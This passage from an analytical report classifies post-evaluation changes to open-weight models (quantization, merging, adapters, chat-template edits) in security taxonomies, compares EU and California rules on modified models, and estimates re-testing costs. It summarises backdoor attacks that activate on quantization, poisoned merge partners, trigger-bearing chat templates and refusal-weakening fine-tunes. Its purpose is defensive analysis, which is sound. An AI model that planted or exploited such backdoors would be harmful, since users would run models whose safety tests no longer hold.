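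A developer's refusal tests at 16 bits therefore seem a good guide to 8-bit versions, and usually to 4- or 5-bit GGUF files, at least for the small models in these studies. For AWQ and GPTQ versions, the same tests can be off by more than 50 points, and for fine-tuned models they can be wrong in either direction. The timing criterion groups all of these changes together, whether they lower a model's refusal rate by two points or sixty.

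## Whether timing, technique or access should define the stage

Whether changes with such different effects on safety belong in one stage depends on what the stages are for. People need to know what has changed since the test to decide whether an approval still applies, and who could have made the change to decide which attackers to guard against.

### The argument for timing

None of the taxonomies described so far defines a stage by the last safety evaluation. Researchers have made separate claims that together support such a definition, though, and one can reconstruct the argument as follows:

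1. A boundary between stages should fall where an assurance about the model stops holding.
2. A safety evaluation gives assurance only about the artifact and configuration that the evaluators tested.
3. People usually quantize and merge open-weight models, and add adapters to them, after the last safety evaluation.
4. These changes therefore form one stage, which begins when the last evaluation ends.

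The best-supported claim is that an evaluation covers only the setup that was tested. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide to testing and running such models, explains that a label such as "4-bit" doesn't identify a quantized file, because files with that label can differ in rounding method, unrounded layers, software and hardware. The guide recommends approving a file only for the model, tools, hardware and kinds of task that somebody measured. It is about answer quality, but the same reasoning applies to refusals and to combinations of adapters. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a stack of merged adapters may erase the safety assumptions under which evaluators tested each one.

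Safety results can still apply to versions of a model that were not tested. In the studies of ordinary compression, refusal tests at 16 bits were a good guide to 8-bit versions. Assurance often weakens gradually as a model moves away from the tested version, so drawing a sharp boundary at the last evaluation is partly a matter of convenience.

The claim that people change models after the last safety evaluation is plausible but poorly measured. Dardini and colleagues describe a "validation–deployment gap", in which a model is tested at full precision and then quantized, and equivalent security tests are not repeated. They don't assume that every military approval process works this way. In their study of hijacked adapters, Li and colleagues assume that the company doesn't repeat its test on the quantized version. Kadadekar writes that many organisations check quality first and may then reduce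 or postpone safety testing, but gives no count.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. They note that the party who quantizes a model is usually not the one who released it. They recorded how well publishers document their conversions, but not whether anyone tested the converted models for safety.

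Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. They imply that a new stage begins after the last evaluation, but not that there is only one such stage or where it ends. Under the definition given earlier, the stage ends when the model goes into use, but assurance can lapse after that too. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) reports an experiment in which an automatic migration of a model file changed the weights behind two of the groups under comparison partway through, without any action by an operator. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, lists new users, new tasks and newly discovered hazards, none of which changes the model, among the reasons a claim about a system can lapse.

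A practical reason to end the stage when use begins is that, before then, whoever is about to run the model can still test the final configuration without exposing anyone to its failures. Afterward, operators have to rely more on monitoring, rollback and updates, which require different skills and equipment. Without this difference, the argument would not justify a single packaging stage with a beginning and an end.

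### Rival rules

The simplest alternative is to define the stage by technique, so that quantizing, merging and adding adapters count as packaging whenever they happen. This rule is easy to apply because investigators can often tell a model's precision or parent models from its file name, and they need no record of anyone's tests. Technique can also predict damage better than timing does. In Kadadekar's tests, for example, refusals fell much further in AWQ and GPTQ versions than in 5-bit GGUF files. But the rule ignores whether anyone tested the modified model.

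*Beyond a Better Score* (2026) offers a precedent from outside security for treating the same operation differently depending on when it happens. It sets out rules for judging AI coding agents that build prediction models for physics data, in tasks that restrict changes after training. An agent may not add a rounding step to a finished model, but it may define and evaluate the same step during training. Judges may treat a file's labels as clues, but they have to establish the order of events from the record of what the agent ran. The precedent supports only part of the timing criterion because its dividing line is the end of training, not a safety evaluation. It also shows a drawback of timing rules, which nobody can apply without a reliable history.

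Batzolis and colleagues use access instead, starting a new stage where the possible attackers, the exposed files or the means of access change. They distinguish four kinds of attacker:

- External adversaries have no legitimate access and work indirectly, for instance by planting text on public websites.
- Insiders, such as the people who label training data, can corrupt it as they produce it.
- Supply-chain intermediaries control files on their way to users, either by running a model hub or by maintaining software that others depend on.
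- End users have legitimate accounts and abuse them.

Their main example separates supervised fine-tuning from alignment. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from sample answers, so the threat comes from whoever supplies them. Alignment trains the model on people's preferences between answers, so the threat comes from whoever states those preferences. A rule based on technique alone could easily put both under fine-tuning.

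The model's 32 stages fall into four layers: Data, Model, Distribution and Application. Optimization, which covers quantization, pruning and merging, is stage 2.5 in the Model layer. It comes before evaluation (2.6), packaging (2.7), signing (2.8) and red teaming (2.9), in which testers deliberately attack the model. The Distribution layer has a separate stage for updates (3.4) because they often reach users automatically and without review.

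Batzolis and colleagues list red teaming, which would usually count as a safety evaluation, after packaging. If the numbering reflects the order of work, their packaging happens before the last evaluation, so the timing criterion would class it as development and the two approaches use "packaging" for different periods.

The list also has no obvious place for a stranger who quantizes a released model, although the principle behind it seems to call for two quantization stages. When a company quantizes its own model, the weights may still be private and the likely attackers are insiders, whereas a stranger works with public weights and is an intermediary users may know nothing about. Batzolis and colleagues call their principle a guiding heuristic, not a formal procedure, and acknowledge that it may group some activities that should be separate.

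Splitting quantization in this way would make the access and timing definitions agree much more closely. Batzolis and colleagues identify three points where responsibility changes hands, and they consider the developer's formal release of the model the most consequential. The developer normally runs its last pre-release test just before that point. Later, the organisation that deploys the model takes on the main responsibility, typically without being able to see the earlier decisions.

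Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat stages as security boundaries as well as steps in time. In their account, packaging and distribution determine whether users can trust the weights, adapters, tokenizer files and code they receive. This approach works well for tampering but less well for changes made in good faith, because a person who quantizes a model on a laptop receives no new file from anyone. No trust boundary separates the tested model from the untested one, which may be why their survey discusses quantization and merging under alignment.

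The published scheme most similar to the timing criterion is probably the one in the fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues, which sorts by date relative to fine-tuning rather than to an evaluation. The survey treats this date as independent of whether the model had safety training. Suppose one person fine-tunes a model, another merges it, and a third fine-tunes the merged model. The merge is post-tuning for the first person and pre-tuning for the third. Any rule that sorts by date has this weakness unless it specifies which event the date is relative to. Li and colleagues use their phases to organise the literature and don't present them as mutually exclusive.

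### The same cases under each rule

The table applies four of these rules to five cases. In every case the developer has tested the 16-bit model, but someone tests again only in the first. The technique column is based on a packaging stage that consists of quantization, merging and adapters. The last two columns extend the published definitions to cases that not all of the papers discuss, so another reader might classify some cases differently.

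| Case | Timing | Technique | Access | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer quantizes the model and tests the quantized file before release | Development | Packaging | Optimization | Alignment |
| A third party converts the model with compromised software | Packaging | Packaging | Optimization, or Distribution on the underlying principle | Packaging |
| A user merges the model with a poisoned one | Packaging | Packaging | Optimization | Packaging or alignment |
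| Someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data and publishes it | Packaging | Fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | Alignment |
| Someone edits the chat template stored with the weights | Packaging | None | Packaging or Distribution | Packaging |

Defining the stage by timing differs most clearly from the other definitions when a developer quantizes its own model and then tests the quantized file. Users receive the file that the developer tested, so no change follows the last safety evaluation. Defining the stage by technique would put this file in the same stage as one from a compromised converter, which nobody tested.

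For the compromised converter, access is more informative than timing. Batzolis and colleagues' category of supply-chain intermediaries includes the people who maintain software libraries, and an attacker who tampers with a conversion tool would probably do it through such a library. Knowing about the library is more useful for preventing the next attack than knowing only that the conversion came after the test.

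A merge with a poisoned model is hard to classify under every rule except technique. Batzolis and colleagues cite backdoors that spread when someone averages the weights of two models as one reason for having an optimization stage, but this puts the attack in the same stage as a developer's honest merge. Under the trust rule, the attack is a supply-chain problem if one looks at the file the user received, or an alignment problem if one looks at the merge. Timing gives a clear answer for the tested parent's line of descent, but the poisoned model may never have had an evaluation of its own.

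The harmless fine-tune is the hardest case for the timing criterion. Training a model for days on new data isn't packaging in any ordinary sense, and the other three rules all put it with training or alignment. The relevant defences, such as checking the training data and repeating the refusal tests, are also found there. Timing adds one useful fact, that nobody has tested the model since the fine-tune, but a catalogue could record this without moving the fine-tune to another stage.

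The edited template shows the advantage of looking beyond the weights. A technique rule that lists only operations on weights doesn't cover it, and neither does the fine-tuning survey, which excludes attacks that act only through the model's input. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* calls attacks that edit the template inference-time because the software runs the template on every request. But the edit is stored in the file, so it survives restarts and is included in every copy. Altered files passed all the automated security scans on the largest platform for sharing open-weight models. The altered template produces exactly the same prompt as the original unless the trigger appears in a message. A user who wants to catch the edit needs to examine the file before using it, so packaging is a more helpful label than inference-time.

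### Whether the stage depends too much on the evaluator

Under the timing criterion, two incident databases could correctly file the same quantization under different stages if one relied on a company that tested the quantized model and the other on a hobbyist who didn't. Researchers would have to agree on whose test to use before they could count packaging attacks.

Taxonomists can often take the reference evaluation from the attack paper, since many papers state which test they assume, as Dardini and colleagues do. For incidents without such a statement, the developer's release test is a reasonable default because it is usually the one outsiders know about. The fine-tuning survey similarly depends on a reference event and is still useful.

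A more serious problem is that the stage depends on the defender's procedure as much as on the attacker's behaviour. Suppose a company tests a hijacked adapter on its 4-bit base instead of the full-precision one, but uses too few prompts and misses the attack. The quantization now counts as development because the company tested after it, even though the attacker uploaded the same file on the same day. The stage is therefore useful to someone who manages approvals, but it is a poor basis for a catalogue of attack methods.

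### Whether it covers too much

If every change to the deployed configuration counts, the stage will include many trivial events. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) suggests how many there could be. In its experiments, five independent programs quantized an 8-billion-weight Llama model with a merged adapter to the same 4-bit format. One program ran twice, once on the weights as they stood after training and once on a saved 16-bit copy, and no two of the six resulting files were identical.

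Even the two files from the same program differed in about 15 of every 100,000 stored values, or roughly a million weights in a model of this size, though all anyone had done was save the model before converting it. Under a strict reading, saving, converting and loading are three separate modifications, each of which puts the result in the packaging stage, even though such small differences may well have no effect on safety.

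One reply is that putting a change in a stage doesn't mean it did any harm, so the response can depend on the size of the change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes assessing the likely impact of each safety-relevant change, with a few targeted tests for minor changes and a new evaluation for those that alter core behaviour. This keeps the workload reasonable, but it means timing alone isn't enough to judge how concerning a change is. Recording the technique alongside the stage helps, since "GPTQ, 4 bits" is a stronger reason for a refusal test than "saved and reloaded".

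### Whether these are "training-time" changes

Another objection is that a packaging stage is unnecessary because attacks of this kind happen at training time. Some taxonomies leave little choice but to classify them that way. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 vulnerabilities into training, inference and deployment. Its training phase covers collecting data and optimizing the weights, and its deployment phase covers integrating the model into applications. Rounding the weights of a finished model fits neither phase. Batzolis and colleagues similarly criticize the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, which puts everything before deployment, even distribution, into a single training phase.

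Taken literally, the label is wrong for ordinary quantization and merging, which change finished weights without any training. Some quantization methods use sample text, but they don't train the model on it. Quantization-aware training does count as training, because the developer simulates the rounding while the model is still learning. Loading an adapter involves no training, although somebody had to train the adapter first. Fine-tuning is training no matter when it happens.

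"Training-time" better describes when an attacker plants something. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes backdoors as behaviour that attackers implant during training, then describes a type that stays dormant until someone quantizes the released model. Dardini and colleagues call quantization a "deployment-stage transformation", although the harmful work in their own attack is a fine-tune that the attacker completes before publishing the model. The same attack can therefore count as training-time or deployment-time, depending on whether one classifies it by the attacker's work or the user's.

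Older taxonomies with a stage between training and deployment don't settle whether timing, technique or access should define the stage. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023), a survey of defences for image classifiers, defines five stages largely by what the defender has to work with. At the post-training stage, the defender has a finished model that may contain a backdoor, and perhaps a small set of clean data. At the deployment stage, the defender has a quantized model on a device and mainly has to stop attackers from altering its weights. Quantization happens somewhere between the two, and neither stage covers how the rounding itself changes the model.

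*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) lists almost the same five phases. Its post-training attacks take place between training and deployment and may involve changing a model's parameters without detection. A compromised converter fits that description well. A user's own quantization happens in the same period but isn't an attack.

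The label affects which defenses people consider. If an attack is called training-time, they will probably think of screening the training data and restricting access to the training computers. Someone who has downloaded a finished model can do neither, but can test the quantized file before using it. Screening the training data would not stop the compromised converter, because the model was clean when training ended.

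### Recording planting, activation and technique

Attacks planted before the evaluation are the main reason not to rely on a single date, since a record with only one date would omit either when the attacker acted or when the danger appeared.

Researchers already separate dates like these when they study backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) classifies attacks by "injection stage", meaning when someone embeds the backdoor. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) splits each attack into an injection phase and an activation phase, but uses "activation" to mean that somebody enters the trigger. The altered model from ETH Zurich that switches to Chinese has three such dates. An attacker might plant the behaviour in February, a user might activate it by quantizing the model in April, and the phrase that triggers it might first appear in a prompt in June. A safety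 test on the quantized file in May could still prevent the harm if it included the phrase.

When an attack is planted matters because it affects which checks can work. Liu and Tsai examined in detail the check of repeating a conversion from the same source and comparing the result with the published file. If the conversion has only one correct result, any difference shows that somebody changed something. This check would expose a dishonest converter, but not a source model that an attacker designed to turn harmful when quantized, because an honest repetition reproduces the harmful file exactly. Both attacks appear in the same quantized file, so a catalogue that recorded only activation would suggest the same defence for both.

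The check is also currently hard to carry out. None of the 198 repositories recorded the software environment needed to repeat the conversion. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the published files from four of them, but couldn't reproduce any of the common 4-bit files using the model cards alone. Once they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each part, they matched seven of eight files exactly on standard PC processors.

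Evidence from fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. In their survey, Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks from different phases and found that defences designed for one phase rarely work against attacks from another. This is a reason for a taxonomy that helps people choose defences to record both when an attacker acted and when the result appeared.

The table records planting, activation and technique separately for the earlier cases. It replaces the developer's tested model with one that turns harmful when quantized. "Before" and "after" refer to the developer's last evaluation.

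| Case | Planting | Activation | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that turns harmful when quantized | Before, by the attacker | After, when a user quantizes it | Quantization |
| Compromised converter | After, during the conversion | At the same moment | Quantization |
| Poisoned merge partner | In the partner, before the merge | After, when a user merges the two | Merging |
| Harmless fine-tune that weakens refusals | None | After, during the training | Fine-tuning |
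| Malicious chat template | After, when someone edits the file | At the same moment | Template edit |

All five belong to packaging when classified by activation, and the other columns record differences that a single stage would hide. An empty planting entry also distinguishes accidents from attacks, which timing alone can't do. Investigators will often have to enter "unknown".

This record weakens the case for defining the stage by timing alone. The harmless fine-tune fits better with other training, and an access rule identifies attackers better. But none of the alternatives to timing reliably separates models that were tested after their last change from models that were not, which anyone relying on an approval needs to know. The most defensible taxonomy probably keeps stages based on access, gives outsiders' changes to released models a separate stage, and marks every entry as before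 or after the relevant evaluation. A taxonomy that does use timing for its packaging stage should sort by activation and name the evaluation it counts from.

Extra fields make a taxonomy more complex. The model by Batzolis and colleagues has 53 units once operations and governance are included. They call complexity its most fundamental limitation and suggest that organisations adopt it gradually. They derived their stages by analysis and leave it to a companion study to test them against known security problems. The timing criterion hasn't had such a test either. A useful test would give several analysts the same incidents and measure how often they agree on the stage under each rule.

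## Legal rules on when a modified model counts as a new one

Lawmakers in the European Union and California have had to decide when a changed model must be assessed again and who is responsible. As of October 2026, none of the rules discussed here uses the last safety evaluation as its dividing line, though the rules for high-risk AI systems and medical devices come close. The others depend mostly on who made the change and how much computing it took.

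### The European Commission's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do.

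The guidelines rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its provider has further duties, including evaluating the model and reducing its risks.

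The Commission treats a provider's own changes to a model differently from changes made by others. It lists quantization and merging among the steps that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore counts everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts, before or after release, as part of the same model's life. A developer that tests and releases a 16-bit model and later publishes a 4-bit version has not created a new model. The developer must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, continue assessing that risk.

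Anyone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of the resulting model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations when the original poses systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ otherwise.

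The legal status of a conversion can thus depend on who does it. If a contractor quantizes a model on the developer's behalf, the result is still part of the original model's lifecycle, but a volunteer who makes an identical file is a separate modifier. When customers fine-tune a model through an API, the Commission suggests that who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights.

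The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

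### The compute behind a merge, a quantization and an adapter

The guidelines give a formula for estimating the training compute $C$ of a typical large language model:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Suppose the released model in the running example has 7 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²³.

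Quantization by simple rounding takes three operations per weight (a division, a rounding and a multiplication). Averaging two models also takes three (two multiplications and an addition). The table's estimates assume that GPTQ and AWQ use 128 passages of sample text, each 2,048 tokens long, and that the adapter was trained on 100 million tokens. Both estimates are deliberately high because they count as much compute per token as training the full model, although LoRA training updates only a small number of weights.

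| Step | Operations | Size relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by averaging | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Quantizing by simple rounding | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Quantizing with sample text | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 19 million |
| Training the adapter | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 50,000 |

None of these comes close to the threshold. Training the adapter took about 8,000 times less compute than even the lower fallback figure of 3.3 × 10²² operations. A person who only loads someone else's adapter uses no training compute at all. Changing the numerical precision of the calculations makes no difference, because the Commission counts every operation equally.

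The number of weights appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. Someone who trains the whole model further reaches the threshold only by using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, which here means over 5 trillion. Few people who fine-tune a downloaded model would use that much text. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

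The Commission counts the compute used to train the combined weights as part of a merged model's cumulative training compute. The guidelines use this cumulative measure to decide whether a model poses systemic risk. They don't make clear whether someone who merges a model with another must also count the other model's training compute toward the one-third threshold.

If so, whether a merge passes the threshold depends on the partner model. A partner fine-tuned from the same base model on 100 million tokens adds 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, as little as the adapter, if the shared base is counted only once. A partner that another company trained from scratch with the same compute as the base model would add 6.3 × 10²³, three times the threshold. Merging two independent models of 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would give a cumulative total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, enough to presume systemic risk even though neither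 parent had enough on its own. Such cases should be rare, since people normally merge related models.

### Small changes with large effects on safety

The compute used to modify a model is a reasonable guide to whether it has become more capable, since that usually takes a lot of training, but a poor guide to whether it has become less safe. In Kadadekar's tests on small models, refusals fell by up to 68 points on one measure after GPTQ quantization, and removing a model's refusals on purpose also takes very little compute.

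The guidelines leave some room for such cases, because the one-third figure is only an indication and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One could argue that removing the refusals of a highly capable model changes its systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* weakens this argument, because it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. It also presents the high threshold as a benefit because most developers can build on existing models without the full burden of regulation.

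The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that a provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above it will alter a model's systemic risk, so the modifier should take on the duties. This implies that the original provider should deal with smaller changes. Quantization, merging and adapters are easy to foresee, at least in general terms, which suggests that the provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk should cover them in its own assessment. It wouldn't have to test each file that others make.

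If the original model doesn't pose systemic risk, a modifier above the threshold mainly has to document the change, describe the new training data and follow a copyright policy. Many of the documentation duties don't apply if the model is free and open-source. The modifier also has to evaluate the model's safety and reduce its risks, but only if the original poses systemic risk. In that case, the modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks at the latest.

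People who drafted the EU's code of practice wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these heavier duties. The developer of the 7-billion-weight model in the example probably wouldn't be one of them, because the model is below the $10^{25}$ presumption threshold by a factor of 16.

### Relying on the assessment of a similar model

Companies with systemic-risk models can voluntarily follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers when to reassess a model.

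Signatories commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and to another if certain conditions arise later. In between, they run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. The Code's examples of trigger points are based on criteria that include time, training compute, stages of development and who has access. Quantization isn't among the examples, but a company could make it a trigger point. Signatories don't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate to the model's risks.

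This gives a developer considerable discretion over its own 4-bit version. It might argue that the assessment of the 16-bit version is still appropriate. That may well be right for dangerous capabilities, since compression seldom makes a model more capable, but the argument is weaker for refusals. The Code also calls for companies to review their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for example because their safeguards have become materially less effective. A quantization that removed many refusals could be such a reason.

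A signatory can also benefit from the assessment of a different model if its own model is "similarly safe or safer". According to the encyclopedia-style summary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company that wants to be excused from using outside evaluators on this ground must show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the Code, partly through comparable benchmark results. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies needn't publish summaries of their safety documents for such models.

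How well this works for derivatives depends on the benchmarks. A heavily compressed model may score no higher than its parent on questions about dangerous biology but still answer requests that the parent would refuse. If the benchmarks measured only capability, the company could class the compressed model as similarly safe. Benchmarks that also test how the model responds to harmful requests would be more informative.

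None of this helps with the files that other people made in the running example. The second party, the third party and the user haven't signed the Code, and they have no systemic-risk duties that it could help them meet.

### California's "substantially modified" models

California's SB 53 uses a different test. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or "other material modifications" that a developer applies to an earlier model.

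A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outsiders were involved. The law therefore requires disclosure when a substantially modified version is released, and any new testing follows from the company's own safety framework.

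SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. One company could count a 4-bit version of its model as substantially modified while another didn't, and both would comply as long as they followed their published frameworks. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they aren't required to define the term.

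The law wouldn't cover the running example, because its base model was trained with about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/160 of the threshold. Even if the base were a frontier model, the people who modified it wouldn't be frontier developers. A frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold when training the model, and a volunteer who quantizes it has not. This would hold even if the quantized copy counted as a frontier model, which someone might argue because its weights come from the same training run.

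By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's legal definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. For derivatives, verification would require reliable records of which model a file came from.

A separate California rule requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they make a "substantial modification" of a generative AI system available to Californians, according to the bill analysis on CalMatters. Because the documentation covers training data, the rule wouldn't lead to a new safety evaluation of a quantized file.

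### The derivatives in California's vetoed bill

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with derivatives much more directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but its definitions cover nearly every step in the running example.

The text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA counts an unmodified copy of a covered model as a "covered model derivative". It also counts a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, which fits a quantized model and probably a merged one. A copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations counts too, which would cover an ordinary fine-tune and probably an adapter. The law firm Pillsbury also lists a copy combined with other software.

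The developer of the original model would have remained largely responsible for these derivatives. Orrick (2024) explained, while the bill was still pending, that a developer would have had safety duties before using or releasing a covered model or a derivative of one. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with enough compute would also have become a developer. Pillsbury reports that in the final version, the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million.

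Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes a draft amendment that set the bill's threshold at 25% of the original model's compute, close to the EU's one third. The final bill instead used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the three thresholds are similar, with the amendment's at 2.5 × 10²⁵ and the EU's at 3.3 × 10²⁵. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, the EU's threshold rises to 3.3 × 10²⁶, while the final bill's would have stayed the same. A relative threshold thus lets people use far more compute to modify a very large model before they take on its provider's duties.

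According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version defined a post-training modification to cover any means of modifying a model's capabilities, including giving the model tools and removing its safeguards. Neither the EU's threshold nor SB 53 mentions the removal of safeguards in its test for modified models.

The bill's approach would have covered more derivatives, but a company that released its weights would have had to think about copies it didn't make and couldn't recall. The alternative is to make each modifier responsible, but many modifiers are hobbyists who can't run a serious evaluation for biological weapons. Both approaches work poorly for a long chain of modifications, since the developer may not know the chain exists and the last modifier may not know which model started it.

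### Changes that a maker plans in advance

The AI Act has another test for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It covers the whole system, not just the model inside it. A "substantial modification" is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or changes its intended purpose. Such a change triggers a new assessment, and anyone other than the provider who makes one takes over the provider's duties.

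If the company in the running example used its model to screen applicants and quantized it after the assessment, it would need to know whether it had planned the change and whether the system still met the requirements, such as those on accuracy. The amount of compute used would be irrelevant. The same applies to adding the adapter or switching to a merged model.

These rules aren't in force yet. The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment postpones the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification, so it is unclear how officials will treat a change in a model's numerical precision.

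US regulators have dealt with the same problem in medical devices for longer. A manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it changes a device already on the market in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule was burdensome for software that learns from new data, because every update might need a review. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

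The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and how it will manage the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan. For example, a company whose software uses a 16-bit model to find tumours in scans could plan to move to a 4-bit version. It could commit to releasing that version under the plan only if it misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of test scans.

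Under such a plan, the manufacturer still has to test the modified version, but the tests and the results that count as good enough are agreed in advance, so the regulator doesn't have to review every change from scratch. An open-weight developer could do something similar by publishing the formats it has tested and the tests that anyone should run on another format. But the medical rule works because one manufacturer remains responsible for the device. Someone who merges two downloaded models has no agreement with a regulator and no duty to follow the developer's test plan.

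### Which rules would catch the example

The table assumes that each model or system is large enough, or used for the right purpose, for the rule to apply. The actual 7-billion-weight model would fall outside both California laws and the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

| Rule | What decides | Who must act | Merged, quantized and adapter versions made by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models, in use | Who made the change and how much compute it took | A modifier above the threshold | Not caught, unless a merge has to count its partner's training |
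| California's SB 53, in force | The developer's own definition | The frontier developer | Not caught |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed | Whether the model was a copy or a limited modification | Mainly the original developer | Quantized and adapter versions caught, merged ones probably |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, postponed | Whether the change was planned and how it affects compliance | The provider, or whoever made the change | Caught if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
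| US medical device law, in force | Possible effect on safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer | Caught when a manufacturer puts one in a device, if the change could significantly affect safety and no plan covers it |

Under these rules, the technique used to modify a model matters very little. SB 1047 came closest to making it matter, by separating fine-tuning from other modifications, but it would have treated both as derivatives. For high-risk systems and medical devices, a change counts only after the product is on the market, and the date of the last test is irrelevant. A company could evaluate a 4-bit version thoroughly after release and still need a new assessment under the high-risk rules if the change was unplanned and affected compliance.

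The timing criterion would therefore need adjusting to work as a legal rule. A duty to re-test every file changed since its last evaluation would cover the harmful GPTQ versions that the compute threshold misses, but it would also apply to every home user who quantizes a model. A narrower duty could apply to organisations that distribute derivatives widely or use them in products. The intermediaries that convert and repackage models for Hugging Face would be good candidates, since one test of a popular file could inform thousands of users.

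## Re-testing derivatives in practice

The timing criterion only classifies changes, but it suggests a strict policy of retesting every modified model before anyone relies on it. Nobody could do this for every derivative, because the number of formats, adapters and merges keeps growing.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose people use one base model in eight formats, including the original 16-bit one. They have also trained five adapters for it and made two merged models from it. Each row of the table adds to the choices a user has.

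| Choices open to a user | Calculation | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Any format | 8 | 8 |
| One adapter or none | 8 × 6 | 48 |
| The base or either merged model | 8 × 6 × 3 | 144 |
| Any set of the five adapters at once | 8 × 32 × 3 | 768 |

The developer tested one of these. The count leaves out different chat templates, and adapters that users add to the weights before quantizing.

Simple refusal tests on 144 models are tedious but possible. Kadadekar used 468 safety prompts per version, which would mean 67,392 answers to score. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, needed two to three minutes per model to test 20 harmful requests on a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, running all 67,392 prompts would take one processor about five to seven days, or less if it handled many prompts at once.

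Finding out what an attacker could do with each version takes far more computation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) calls exhaustive testing of this kind computationally prohibitive. Even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its training data, length, algorithm and step size. With three options for each, a tester would need 81 training runs per version, or 11,664 for all 144 versions.

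### Running the same tests before and after a change

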